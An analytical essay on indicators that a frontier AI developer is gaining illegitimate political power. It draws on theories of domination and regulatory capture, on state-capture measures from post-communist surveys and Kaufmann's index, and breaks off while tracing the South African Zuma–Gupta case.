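# Indicators that an AI developer is accumulating illegitimate political power

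## What illegitimate political power means for a company

Companies in democracies routinely take part in politics. They lobby legislators, sue agencies over rules they dislike, hire former officials for their knowledge and, in many countries, spend money on elections. Democracies generally protect much of this activity, partly because legislatures often write bad rules for an industry when they haven't heard from it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, engage in politics in the same ways as banks, airlines and drug makers. The practical questions are when this activity gives a company power that a democracy should not accept, and whether outsiders could notice early enough to act.

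Illegitimate political power is influence over public decisions that the people affected have not authorised and cannot effectively contest or withdraw. Public decisions include laws, regulations, contracts, prosecutions and choices not to enforce a rule. Its opposite is democratic accountability, in which voters, legislatures, courts and regulators can make the company explain itself, and can sanction or correct it. Some writers on AI worry about the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize control of a state. Most of what an outsider could observe falls somewhere between that and full accountability, where a company still answers to somebody, but to fewer people or less often than it used to.

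### Power, and three tests of its legitimacy

The usual starting point is the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, which *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reports as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. In "The Concept of Power" (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a version that is easier to check, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To show that a developer had power over a legislature in Dahl's sense, one has to establish what the legislature would have done without the developer, which nobody can observe directly. For example, a bill that failed after a company opposed it might have failed anyway.

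Weber's mention of resistance can also mislead, because companies and governments often want the same thing. Singh and Reuel sort the dealings between AI companies and states into four kinds, according to which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. Their examples include firms that refuse data-sharing orders and governments that promote firms as national champions. So a company can become harder for voters to check while on excellent terms with the government, and a public quarrel with ministers is a poor indicator of whether it has escaped control.

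Neither definition distinguishes legitimate power from illegitimate power. A judge, for example, has power over the parties in court, and few people object. Three tests help to tell the two kinds of power apart.

The first is whether the people affected, or somebody they can remove from office, authorised the company's influence. A legislative committee that invites a company to testify authorises the testimony, and an agency that signs a contract authorises the service described in it, but neither authorises the company to decide what the law will be.

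The second test of legitimacy is contestability. People affected by a company's decision should be able to find out about it and challenge it somewhere the company does not control, with some chance of changing it.

Both tests have a parallel in the work of Philip Pettit, a philosopher who has revived the old republican tradition of thought about freedom. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) describes three forms of control that a people needs over its government. Selectional control is the power to elect officials, or to have them appointed under transparent constraints. Contestatory control depends on information about what government is doing and on ways to challenge it through the courts, the media and street protest. Disciplinary control comes from the rule of law, checks and balances and entrenched rights, which leave officials less able to resist the other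 two. Pettit designed the scheme for states, and it applies to a company only to the extent that the company has a share in a public decision, so the public does not need to elect the board of a bakery.

The third test, freedom from domination, comes directly from Pettit. In his sense, a person is dominated when they are subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other. He explains this by amending an image from Isaiah Berlin, for whom a choice is free when all the doors in front of the chooser are open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at discretion. The chooser may walk through whichever door they like for years, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control. *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an eighteenth-century version of the argument. The American colonists may have paid London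 only a penny in tax, but a government that could take that penny could also take their last one.

Domination comes in degrees. It grows with one party's ability to interfere with another at its own discretion, which Pettit takes to mean with little or no difficulty or danger. This makes domination easier to observe, because the difficulty or danger a company would face if it used its power is sometimes documented.

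A company that passes the first two tests, authorisation and contestability, will often pass the third, but not always. The first two apply most easily to decisions that somebody has taken, and standby power may leave no decision to examine, because officials who know that a company can hurt them adjust in advance.

Pettit's standard allows some unequal influence. He accepts that free citizens will differ in wealth and that only some will have access to the mass media, though he would constrain who controls those media. He also expects every law to disappoint someone. For such cases he proposes a "tough-luck test", by which the losers should have reason to think that the result was bad luck under a system whose control they share equally, rather than the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. A company that wins a vote after open hearings, against opponents who had a fair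 chance, can pass this test, which is rightly lenient toward ordinary lobbying.

In a harder, hypothetical case, a company called Halden supplies the AI system that a state's benefits agency uses to decide claims. The agency bought the system through an open tender and then laid off its claims staff. Either side can end the contract with ninety days' notice, but rebuilding the claims department would take two years. A legislator drafts a bill that would require outside audits of such systems. Halden's head of government affairs tells the governor's office, politely and truthfully, that the company would probably end the contract if the bill passed. The bill never comes to a vote, and nobody drafts another the following year.

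Halden has not bribed anyone, lied to anyone or broken any law. But the state only authorised the purchase of software, and nobody authorised the supplier to decide whether audits would become law. A claimant wrongly refused by the system cannot contest the outcome, because there was no vote, published reason or order to appeal against. In the second year, Halden exercises standby control without taking any action.

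The legislature was formally free to pass the bill and bear the consequences, which is why the definition needs the word "effectively". The problem is mostly that the notice period is ninety days, while replacing Halden would take the agency two years. If the agency could replace Halden within the notice period, the same telephone call would be ordinary lobbying and the governor could ignore it.

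### Private government and the right to leave

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts instead from the power that companies hold over their own employees. She argues that government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and back them with sanctions, so the state is only one kind of government. A government is private, in her sense, with respect to the people under it if they have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it take their interests into account. The same thing can therefore be private to some people and public to others, as a club's affairs are private to outsiders but public to its members.

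Anderson thinks most American workplaces fit the description. Macedo's *Introduction* to the book summarises her reasons. Under employment at will, the default rule in the United States, workers in effect give up all their rights against the employer while they hold the job, except those that the law specifically guarantees. The employer's authority can extend to speech and conduct outside working hours, and only about half of American workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty. Anderson accepts that managers need some discretion, because no contract can foresee everything a job will require, but she objects that their discretion extends much further than production needs.

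Her preface says that Walmart forbids casual remarks on duty as "time theft", and that Apple's retail workers lose up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting to have their bags searched. It also says that millions of workers face pressure from employers to support particular political causes or candidates. Only this last example concerns political power in the sense defined above, because the employer is using its power over workers to gain influence over public decisions. In the other two, the employer governs its workers without affecting any public decision.

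The economist Tyler Cowen, one of four commentators in the book, objects that workers can leave. In *Tanner lecture comment* (Cowen 2015), the version he wrote for the lectures behind the book, he says he does not worry much about the dictatorial power of companies if the costs of leaving are relatively low. He doubts that employers have much monopsony power, meaning market power over the workers they hire, and cites a study which found that Walmart lacks it in most regions outside parts of the rural South and centre of the United States. He also argues that economic theory does not predict less freedom at work even where an employer has such power. The firm may offer more freedom so that it can pay lower wages, much as a monopolist may find it most profitable to sell a high-quality product.

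Cowen also thinks that employers' discretion often serves other workers. A company that dismisses someone over a racist post, for example, may be protecting that person's colleagues. He judges the abuses to be relatively few and the alternatives expensive, citing an estimate that codetermination in Germany, where workers sit on company boards, costs about 26 per cent of shareholder value. But he concedes that many jobs are too hard to leave, because health insurance, retirement benefits and immigration status tie people to particular employers. He attributes those ties largely to regulation and tax law.

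Anderson replies that a right to leave may restrain a ruler but does not make the ruler accountable. In a line Macedo quotes, she says that denying an employer's authority because workers can quit is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. She accepts that the costs and benefits of different arrangements must be weighed, but she disputes Cowen's view that abuse is rare, pointing to wage theft, unpredictable schedules and sexual harassment among less skilled workers. Anderson says workers get respect and autonomy roughly in proportion to their market value, which suggests that the workers who most need protection get the least from the threat to quit. Workers therefore need some say in decisions about their work as well as the right to leave, even if full workplace democracy is not feasible.

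The exchange did not settle how common the abuses are, which is an empirical question. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* sets out the evidence that Anderson's critics would have to provide, but does not reach a complete verdict. The answer matters much less for political power, because Cowen's argument works to the extent that people can leave. A sought-after engineer can move from one AI developer to another, but a resident of a state can escape its laws only by moving away, and Halden's claimants have no other benefits agency to apply to.

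Another commentator, the philosopher Niko Kolodny, gave three reasons why subordination at work may be less troubling than political subordination. In Macedo's summary, leaving a job is generally easier than leaving a country, people consent more fully to where they work, and a democratic state ultimately controls how workplaces are run. The third reason supports a company's authority over its staff only if the state is independent of the company. If employers came to write the law on secrecy agreements or dismissals, citizens would no longer control the workplace from outside, and Anderson's criticism would be much harder to answer.

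### Corruption, state capture and regulatory capture

The literature on corruption has its own vocabulary for companies that bend the state, and three of its terms are easy to confuse.

Administrative corruption means paying or pressing officials to bend the application of existing rules. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) gives an example from the early 1990s, when the economist Daniel Kaufmann arrived in Kyiv as the first head of the World Bank's mission there. To rent an office, he needed the agreement of a senior official in the Ministry of Real Estate. By his account, the official brought a lawyer and a short document for him to sign, committing him to pay tens of thousands of dollars into a private account in Vienna. Kaufmann walked out. This was administrative corruption because the official was selling his power to apply an existing rule, without proposing to change it.

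State capture occurs when powerful actors shape the rules themselves for their own benefit. Kaufmann, who helped introduce the term and measure the practice by surveying firms in post-communist countries, considers it different in kind from ordinary corruption, not just in degree. He adds that state capture is often legal, since the captors may have shaped the relevant laws. Early research focused on private firms as captors, and later scholars added politicians and parties. *State Capture*, a guide by Saunders and Malone for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, therefore defines it by its effect: individuals or groups gain so much influence over state institutions that those institutions use public power for the captors' private interests at the expense of the public interest.

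The distinction between administrative corruption and state capture affects where to look for signs that an AI developer is gaining illegitimate power. If a company paid a procurement official to overlook a failed security test, that would be administrative corruption, which auditors and police know how to search for. A statute exempting developers from the test might be state capture, but an auditor would find no violation because every official would be applying the law as written.

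Halden fits neither term well. Its governor may have dropped the audit bill out of honest concern for people who needed their benefits paid, in which case nobody inside the state served a private interest. Illegitimate political power is a broader concept because it depends on whether citizens kept control of the decision, whatever the decision-makers' motives.

Regulatory capture is narrower. It occurs when the regulation of an industry is directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of that industry. George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) makes the classic argument, starting from the one resource the state shares with no private firm, the power to coerce. A government can tax people and forbid them to trade, so it can make an industry richer than the market would.

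Stigler then named four things an industry would want from such a power: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, control over substitutes and complements for its products, and fixed prices. Subsidies attract new firms that will share them unless something keeps those firms out, so an established industry will tend to prefer barriers to entry.

A small industry can get its way against a large public because political decisions involve everyone at once, including people who know and care little about the matter, whereas in a market people decide only about the things they buy. If a regulation costs each household a few dollars a year, no household has much reason to study it, but the few firms that gain millions from it have a strong reason to organise. Politicians need votes and money, which the industry can supply through contributions, campaign work and jobs in return for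 the regulation. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit.

One of his tests of the idea used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. Limits tended to be higher in states with many farm trucks and lower in states where trucks threatened the railways' business more directly. This pattern fits the theory and shows that the rules followed the balance of interests, but it provides little evidence of what any railway did to bring that about.

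That weakness is the target of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. They objected that scholars had been too quick to diagnose capture wherever an industry gained from a rule. Public and private interests sometimes coincide. Airlines benefit from rules that keep aircraft from crashing, and so do passengers. On the stricter standard that Carpenter and Moss set, a claim of capture has to establish three things:

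1. A stated account of the public interest in the matter, specific enough that somebody could dispute it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the interest of the industry.
3. Intent and action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, plausible as at least part of its cause.

The collection also covers what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which industries may use their influence to weaken regulation. Stigler gave this less attention than industries' efforts to acquire regulation.

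An example from Saunders and Malone shows how much evidence the third condition requires. Indonesia requires coal companies to sell a share of their output domestically at a set price, so that people there have enough electricity. But the responsible public bodies set the penalties so low that companies can easily break the rule, so the policy appears to run against the stated public interest. Saunders and Malone rightly report capture only as a possible reason, since weak penalties can also come from haste, bad arithmetic or fear of closing mines. Establishing capture would require evidence that the industry influenced the penalties, such as drafts it supplied or meetings after which the figures changed.

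Knowing who would gain from an AI regulation is not enough to tell why a developer supports or opposes it. A leading developer that asks for a licensing system for powerful models may want to keep out competitors, as Stigler's reasoning suggests, or its managers may believe the models are dangerous. A developer that opposes licensing may want to escape oversight, or may think the proposed law is badly drafted.

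The Carpenter and Moss standard is right for a final judgment, but it is less suited to early warning because evidence of intent tends to surface late, through lawsuits, leaks or official inquiries. Anyone who wants to act before then has to work with weaker evidence and be careful not to conclude too much from it.

### When a sign is evidence

A warning sign is an observable fact that is more common among companies that are escaping accountability than among those that are not. Almost every large company in a regulated industry employs lobbyists, so learning that an AI developer has hired some should not change an observer's opinion. A warning sign that is rare among accountable companies is stronger evidence. Statisticians measure this strength with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among companies escaping accountability than among accountable ones.

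Saunders and Malone give six indicators of state capture: state action contrary to the public interest, nepotism, close relations between the state and business, control over the process of constitutional change, unlawful or unprincipled public action, and manipulative foreign influence. They sensibly present these as an early-warning system that should prompt an investigation, and they concede that suspicious conduct is often hard to tell from "robust partisan politics" or competitive business. The list has two limits when applied to a company. Its illustrations come from countries where somebody already suspected capture or misconduct, so they don't show how often the same signs appear where government works well. The first indicator is also part of their definition of state capture, so by the time someone has established that a public body serves a private interest against the public one,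 it is too late for an early warning.

The revolving door, the movement of people between public office and the companies that office oversees or buys from, illustrates the problem. Saunders and Malone note that retired officials commonly took senior posts in South Korea's shipping industry, and that some observers blame the practice in part for the regulatory failures behind the 2014 Sewol ferry accident. But a regulator that understands ships will employ people whom shipping companies also want to hire, and a regulator that understands AI models will employ people whom AI developers want. A count of such moves is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common they are in industries that regulators oversee effectively.

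False positives, in which the sign appears although the company remains accountable, harm people. If critics treat every lobbying campaign as a seizure of power, they discourage lawful argument and give officials a respectable excuse to punish companies whose views they dislike. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to heed a warning when a company does seize power.

Four questions keep the evidence in any particular case honest:

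1. **What could be seen?** The sign has to be something that a journalist, legislator, regulator or member of the public could have observed. A private intention does not count, though a contract or a court filing does.
2. **When could it be seen?** Much that looks obvious after an inquiry was in nobody's hands beforehand. A fact that emerged only once the harm was done may help to prove a case, but it could not have warned anyone.
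3. **What innocent explanation exists?** This means the best account that a fair-minded defender of the company could give, together with some idea of how often that account is true.
4. **What happened next?** If a court ruled against the company and it complied, or voters removed its allies and policy changed, the checks were working. If the company ignored the ruling, or the policy survived every attempt to reverse it, the earlier sign deserves more weight.

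In Halden's case, an outsider could have seen the notice period and the dismissal of the claims staff before anyone drafted the audit bill, but the telephone call would have stayed private. The innocent explanation for the bill's failure is plausible, since legislatures drop most bills, often for mundane reasons. That explanation could be tested later if the agency rebuilt its claims department and somebody reintroduced the bill.

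## Post-communist economies: how state capture was first measured

Economists first measured state capture in the countries that left communism after 1989. Governments there were writing their basic laws while handing out state property, so a firm could gain far more by shaping a law than by bribing an inspector. Daniel Kaufmann's first surveys in the region covered petty bribery rather than influence over laws. *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'* (Kaufmann 2025) reproduces a list of average unofficial fees from 1996. Registering a business cost $176 in Ukraine and $288 in Russia, and a telephone line cost $894 and $1,071.

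A price list of this kind records only administrative corruption. Kaufmann and Joel Hellman, who worked at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), suspected that the most powerful firms were shaping the rules instead. To test this, they needed a survey that measured the two activities separately.

### The 1999 survey

The World Bank and the EBRD carried out that survey, the Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey, in 1999. It covered nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, including Estonia, Albania, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The researchers drew firms at random from business directories, with minimum quotas to keep each national sample representative. They asked managers about their own firm's experience rather than asking them to compare countries, which few could have done reliably.

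The questions on capture concerned five practices:

- payments to members of parliament for their votes on legislation
- payments for presidential decrees
- payments for court rulings, with criminal and civil courts treated separately
- the mishandling of funds by the central bank
- private contributions to political parties and election campaigns

Managers reported whether each practice had directly and significantly affected their business. For each practice, the researchers calculated the share of a country's firms that reported such an effect, then averaged the shares to get the country's capture index. In a hypothetical country, 30 per cent of firms report an effect from the sale of votes, 25 per cent from decrees, 20 per cent from criminal court decisions, 25 per cent from civil court decisions, 20 per cent from the central bank and 30 per cent from party finance. The average of these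 six shares gives an index of 25 per cent.

Managers have less reason to hide harm done to their firms than their own wrongdoing, so asking about effects was a sensible way to study something that the people responsible would deny. To find out who was doing the buying, the researchers used other answers to identify "captor firms", which had themselves given officials private benefits to influence laws or regulations.

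In *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann measured "state capture" separately from "influence", a distinction that matters a great deal for AI companies. Firms engaged in state capture if they shaped the rules through private payments to officials and politicians, and had influence if they shaped the rules without paying anyone. Large, old firms with formal ties to the state tended to have inherited their influence, while new firms without such ties turned to capture to compete with them.

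Capture and influence were both associated with specific benefits for the firm, but administrative corruption was not. Bribing inspectors, for example, mostly gave firms no lasting advantage.

### What captors gained and what others lost

By the late 1990s, Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan had very high levels of capture, while the Baltic states and several other countries in central and eastern Europe had largely avoided it. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's written evidence to a South African commission of inquiry in 2018, reports that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms. They were also more than five times as likely to have seen their property rights become more secure. In low-capture countries, captor firms had few advantages.

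State capture harmed other firms. In high-capture economies, the enterprise sector as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate it did in low-capture ones, and the average firm's property was less secure. Private investment was lower, and small and medium-sized businesses found it harder to enter the market. Captors were in effect buying themselves protection that the state should have provided to everyone.

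A survey of this kind cannot establish which way the causation ran. Firms that were already growing fast may have had more money to spend on officials. The low-capture countries provide some evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out. Fast-growing firms there had spare money too, yet the firms that paid officials did not grow faster than others.

Hellman had already argued that capture lasts because firms that profit from partial reforms have a reason to block further reform. For example, a trader who buys oil at a controlled domestic price and sells it abroad at the world price loses that profit as soon as the government frees the domestic price. As Hellman and Kaufmann recall, Hellman called the result a "partial reform equilibrium", in which a few firms use their concentrated gains to defend the distortions that produced them.

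Political competition appeared to weaken this pattern. Post-communist countries where governments changed more often went much further with economic reform. Among countries reforming at the same pace, capture was also much lower where civil liberties were stronger. Kaufmann cautions that the link between competition and low capture does not prove that one caused the other.

The 1999 index counts illicit payments, which limits its use for judging an AI developer. Frontier developers in democracies mostly seek influence through lobbying, election spending, expertise and contracts, nearly all of it legal. Halden, the hypothetical supplier of a state's benefits system, made no illicit payments, so it would not count as a captor firm. In the 2000 paper's terms, Halden had influence, which Hellman and colleagues did not regard as wrong in itself. They wanted reforms to steer firms towards more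 legitimate forms of influence, through more transparency, political accountability and economic competition.

### Crony bias

Hellman and Kaufmann soon developed a measure that did not depend on payments. In the 2002 round of the survey, managers rated how much influence various groups had actually had on recently enacted national laws, rules and regulations with a substantial impact on their business. The groups included domestic competitors, foreign firms, labour unions, organised crime, the military, the manager's own business association, and individuals or firms with close personal ties to political leaders. For each firm, the researchers then calculated what they called crony bias:

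crony bias = influence of those with close ties to political leaders − influence of the firm's own business association

A country's score is the average of its firms' results. In the example below, four invented firms rate influence from 0 (none) to 4 (decisive).

| Firm | Politically connected actors | Own business association | Crony bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
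| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The four scores add up to 3, so the country's crony bias is 0.75. A score of zero would mean that, on average, managers thought personal ties to politicians had no more influence than an association that firms can openly join. The subtraction also removes some of the effect of a manager's temperament. If the manager of firm B were gloomier and rated every group one point higher, the difference would still be 1.

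Crony bias comes closer to measuring illegitimate power than the 1999 index does, because it measures unequal influence over rules whether or not anyone broke the law. But the question covered only enacted laws, so it would miss a company whose main achievement was stopping a bill, as Halden's was. Crony bias also counts influence through a business association as legitimate. If one AI developer dominated its industry's association, managers might rate the association as highly influential, and crony bias would fall even though the developer had gained power.

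The answers are also perceptions. Managers who lost a political fight may overrate the winner's connections, and they may know little about how officials drafted a rule. Surveying a second group partly addresses this. A survey in Peru in 2000, which Kaufmann reproduces, asked both firms and public officials which groups had undue influence on the state. If firms and officials name the same group, the finding is harder to dismiss as a grievance.

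For a few years, the World Economic Forum asked similar questions of more than 7,000 firms in over a hundred countries. The answers pointed to low capture in Scandinavia and much higher capture in many other countries, including the United States. They also showed that capture was common in many rich countries where ordinary bribery was fairly rare. The Forum later dropped the questions when it shortened the survey.

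### Risky contracts in Hungary

Later researchers looked for records that did not depend on opinion. Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth used Hungarian public procurement announcements from 2009 to 2012. As Kaufmann describes their method, they checked each tender for small warning signs, such as a very short deadline for bids, which favours a supplier that already knows the contract is coming. They used these signs to build a Corruption Risk Index, which estimates how likely it is that corruption occurred in the tender.

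They then mapped the contracts as a network to see which public bodies and suppliers had risky dealings with each other. High-risk contracts scattered across many buyers and sellers suggest ordinary corruption, in which individual officials take opportunities as they arise. Fazekas and Tóth treated dense clusters, in which organisations with high corruption risk dealt mainly with each other, as state capture. By this measure, capture can vary in degree and from one part of the state to another, so one ministry can be inside a cluster while a neighbouring agency buys honestly.

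The risk scores are still proxies. An agency may set a short deadline because a flood has damaged its offices or somebody forgot to start the tender in time. A cluster is more informative than a single bad tender, since such accidents should not keep favouring the same suppliers.

EPICENTER's *Autocracy Playbook* (2026) recounts how Hungarian voters ended sixteen uninterrupted years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party on 12 April 2026, and Orbán conceded. By EPICENTER's account, the party had spent much of that time skewing the electoral process in its own favour. So a country can show strong signs of capture and still have an electorate able to remove the government. But in Hungary this took sixteen years, and the new government has to repair institutions that eroded over the whole period.

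### Capture risk in American states

McCann and co-authors (2021) applied the idea to the fifty American states, assessing how far each state's executive, legislature and courts were at risk of capture by the state's dominant industries. Kaufmann reports that they compiled 58 indicators for the years 2010 to 2020 from data on campaign finance, lobbying, industry size, ethics rules and transparency. They sorted these into four groups: influence, obligation and power; infiltration; weak ethics constraints; and transparency and visibility.

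Of these instruments, this one has the subject closest to the politics of AI companies, because it deals with legal activity in a rich democracy and much American AI legislation comes from the states. It combines facts about what an industry does (campaign money and lobbying) with facts about a state's defences (ethics rules and transparency). An observer of a single company should keep these separate, because the defences are the same for every company operating in the state. If a developer spends heavily in a state with strong disclosure laws, it leaves a record that journalists and opponents can use. Equally heavy spending may be much harder to find in a state with weak laws.

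The study used proxies to measure the risk of state capture. A high score means that conditions favour capture by a dominant industry, but it doesn't show that any industry has captured the state.

### A global index

Kaufmann's own State Capture Index is the most ambitious of these instruments. It covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, in nine three-year periods, and runs from 0 for the least capture to 100 for the most. Kaufmann built it from 19 variables that other organisations already published, arranged in three components:

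1. **Captured rule of law.** Five variables cover corruption in the legislature, judiciary, executive and media, and the high court's lack of independence.
2. **Captured political access and policy.** Six variables cover the political power of the rich, disclosure of campaign donations, vote buying, public spending that favours particular groups, how leaders justify their policies, and how widely they consult.
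3. **Enabling environment.** Eight variables cover weaknesses in national governance and the shares of income and wealth held by the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent.

Kaufmann ranks countries by percentile on each component and takes the simple average of the three ranks. Economic inequality makes up half of the third component and therefore about a sixth of the whole index. Disclosure of campaign donations bears much more directly on corporate influence, but it is half of one of four terms in the second component, so its weight is only one twenty-fourth, or about 4 per cent. A country's overall score might barely change if it stopped requiring companies to disclose their political donations.

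Kaufmann accepts that other researchers may choose different variables and weights. He warns that differences of less than about five to eight points are not meaningful.

The main finding is that capture and ordinary corruption are related but not interchangeable. In 2020–2022, the two rankings differed by at least ten percentile points for 78 of the 172 countries. Rich countries as a group looked worse on capture than on corruption, and in Kaufmann's 2024 summary the gap was especially wide in the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. He suggests that elites in countries with strong courts may prefer to change the law because breaking it is too risky. This is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the index, because none of its 19 variables records who changed a law or why.

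The American score rose substantially but unevenly after 1996. It climbed sharply from 2017, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and had begun to fall by the end of the series. The United States started below Chile and caught up with it, while Uruguay's score declined and Norway's remained very low. Kaufmann plots all four countries on a scale that stops at 40, so even the highest American score was in the lower half of the index.

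Kaufmann thinks changes in the American series probably reflect, at least in part, which government was in power. If so, the series would be a poor guide to the power of companies, which follows elections less closely.

In June 2025 Kaufmann was still presenting data that ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he described the index as preliminary work in progress. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) is more recent. It gave the United States 64 out of 100, Canada 75 and the United Kingdom 70, with higher scores meaning less perceived corruption. But Kaufmann built his index because he thought such measures overlooked legal forms of capture, so these scores are not a substitute for newer data from it.

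### Who is capturing whom

A global index of state capture is difficult partly because the concept has grown to include politicians as captors, which Kaufmann describes as a move from capture of the state to capture by the state. According to Ismail (2025), the term now generally refers to close collusion between the state, usually the executive, and a small group outside it, usually wealthy businesspeople.

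Russia shows how quickly the roles of business and government can change. In July 2000 Vladimir Putin told the country's business leaders that they had largely formed the state themselves, through political structures under their control, and should not "blame the mirror". *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard* (2025), an article in The Economist, described Russia as a state that Putin treats as private property. The article also identifies two separate risks in the United States: a president who claims powers he should not have, and moguls such as Elon Musk.

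The index does not score these two risks separately. A country's score could rise because a president intimidates AI companies or because an AI company dictates policy to a president, but only in the second case has a company captured the state. Kaufmann himself worries that if the concept widens without limit, nobody will be able to say what isn't state capture.

### Applying the measures to one company

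A country's score is the same for every company in it, so it cannot help an observer tell an AI developer that is escaping accountability from a competitor that is not. It can still affect how much weight to give a sign about a particular company. In 1999, captor firms gained a great deal in countries where capture was widespread and very little elsewhere. This suggests that the same conduct by a developer is more worrying where courts, legislatures and the press are already weak.

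Studies that scored individual firms offer more useful methods, and Kaufmann reviews several of them. Slinko, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2005) counted the provisions in Russian regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 that gave particular firms preferential treatment. They measured a firm's political power as its share of the preferences given to the region's five most favoured firms that year. A firm that received 10 of those five firms' 20 preferences would score 0.5. Firms with more political power performed substantially better in the short and long run. Where preferences were more concentrated, firms without political power did worse, small businesses grew less and the region collected less tax.

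The economist Mara Faccio counted a company as politically connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a head of government, a minister or a member of parliament. Her database covered more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries, and she and two co-authors used part of it to study 450 connected companies in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002. They found that governments were more likely to bail out connected firms, and that these firms performed worse after a bailout than other rescued firms. Papadimitri and co-authors (2021) found that American commercial banks with more political influence were less likely to face formal enforcement action from regulators. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* lists cheaper lending by public banks to connected firms as another common mechanism. A public loan for a data centre could be a modern equivalent.

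Raymond Fisman's 2001 study of Indonesia estimated the market value of political connections. He compared how the share prices of companies with closer and looser ties to President Suharto moved when rumours spread that Suharto was ill. The well-connected companies lost value, which suggests that investors attributed a large part of their worth to his favour. A similar test of an AI developer would need publicly traded shares and a sudden event that threatened the company's political ties without otherwise affecting its business.

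Several of these measures use records that an outsider could collect for a single AI developer, but the outsider would have to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

| Measure | What to collect for one developer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crony bias | Ratings by rivals, officials and public-interest groups of its influence on a named law | It gave lawmakers the best evidence, in public |
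| Share of preferences | Exemptions, waivers and subsidies that it received, as a share of those that all AI companies received | It is the only company doing what the rule covers |
| Contract risk | Its public contracts that had very short deadlines or no other bidder | The need was urgent, or no rival product met it |
| Political connections | Officers and large shareholders who hold public office | They have no say over the company's affairs |
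| Enforcement | Investigations and penalties, compared with similar companies | It complies with the rules better than others do |

The share of preferences is probably the best of these for early warning. It relies on published documents, an observer can update it each time a legislature or agency acts, and it measures what the company received rather than only what it attempted, unlike a count of lobbyists. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a preference. A safety rule that only the largest developers can afford to follow might be a barrier against competitors or a reasonable response to the risks of large models, and an observer often can't tell which from the text of the rule.

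All five measures also need a comparison group, which is much harder to find for AI. Hellman and his colleagues had nearly 4,000 firms, and Faccio had 20,000, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a pattern among five or six of them could easily be chance. An observer can instead compare a developer with companies in other concentrated industries, such as banking or defence, or with its own earlier record. Neither comparison gives the statistical confidence of a large survey, but outsiders have a specific reason to investigate if a developer's share of exemptions and uncontested contracts rises year after year while its rivals' shares do not.

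## South Africa under Jacob Zuma: the signs that came before proven capture

South Africa under Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018, shows the order in which signs of capture appeared, which surveys and indices seldom do. Journalists, an ombudswoman, leaked emails and hundreds of witnesses established the dates of a long series of events, and an official inquiry then concluded that they amounted to state capture.

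Three brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, were at the centre of the case. Their family moved to South Africa in 1993 and built businesses in computers, mining and media. A commission under the judge Raymond Zondo heard more than 400 days of testimony about the brothers and their allies in the state, and published about 5,600 pages of findings, according to Malay Mail (2022). In the first part of its report, the commission concluded that "state capture has been established", as quoted in Engineering News' *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*. In the fourth part, it found that the Guptas had recognised very early that Zuma's character would let them use him for their own business interests, as Davis (2022) recounts in *Zuma was at the Guptas' beck and call*.

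MyJoyOnline reports that Zuma and the Guptas deny any wrongdoing. The commission of inquiry could not convict anyone, but its findings are much firmer than what most suspected cases of capture produce.

### What the public could see before October 2016

The first visible sign was Zuma's friendship with the Gupta family, whom he acknowledged knowing well. His son Duduzane was their business partner. In December 2010 the family launched *The New Age*, a newspaper friendly to the government, and by early 2013 journalists were reporting that state companies paid to sponsor its breakfast events. Presidents often have rich friends and governments advertise in newspapers, so these facts were only weak evidence of capture.

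In April 2013 a chartered aircraft carrying guests to a Gupta family wedding landed at Waterkloof, an air force base near Pretoria that was not meant for private visitors. The government's own inquiry blamed officials, chiefly the head of state protocol, Bruce Koloane, yet he later became ambassador to the Netherlands. The same year, investigative journalists questioned a dairy project in the Free State province, where the provincial government was paying large sums to a company with links to the Guptas and little farming experience.

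From 2014 the changes reached bodies that could investigate powerful people. Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to head the revenue service in September, and many of its senior officials left over the following months. Their departures appeared justified at the time because the *Sunday Times*, a leading newspaper, had reported that the service ran a "rogue" spying unit. The paper apologised in April 2016, about eighteen months after its coverage began. The minister of police suspended the head of the Hawks, the police unit for serious crime, in December 2014, and Robert McBride, the head of the police watchdog, in March 2015.

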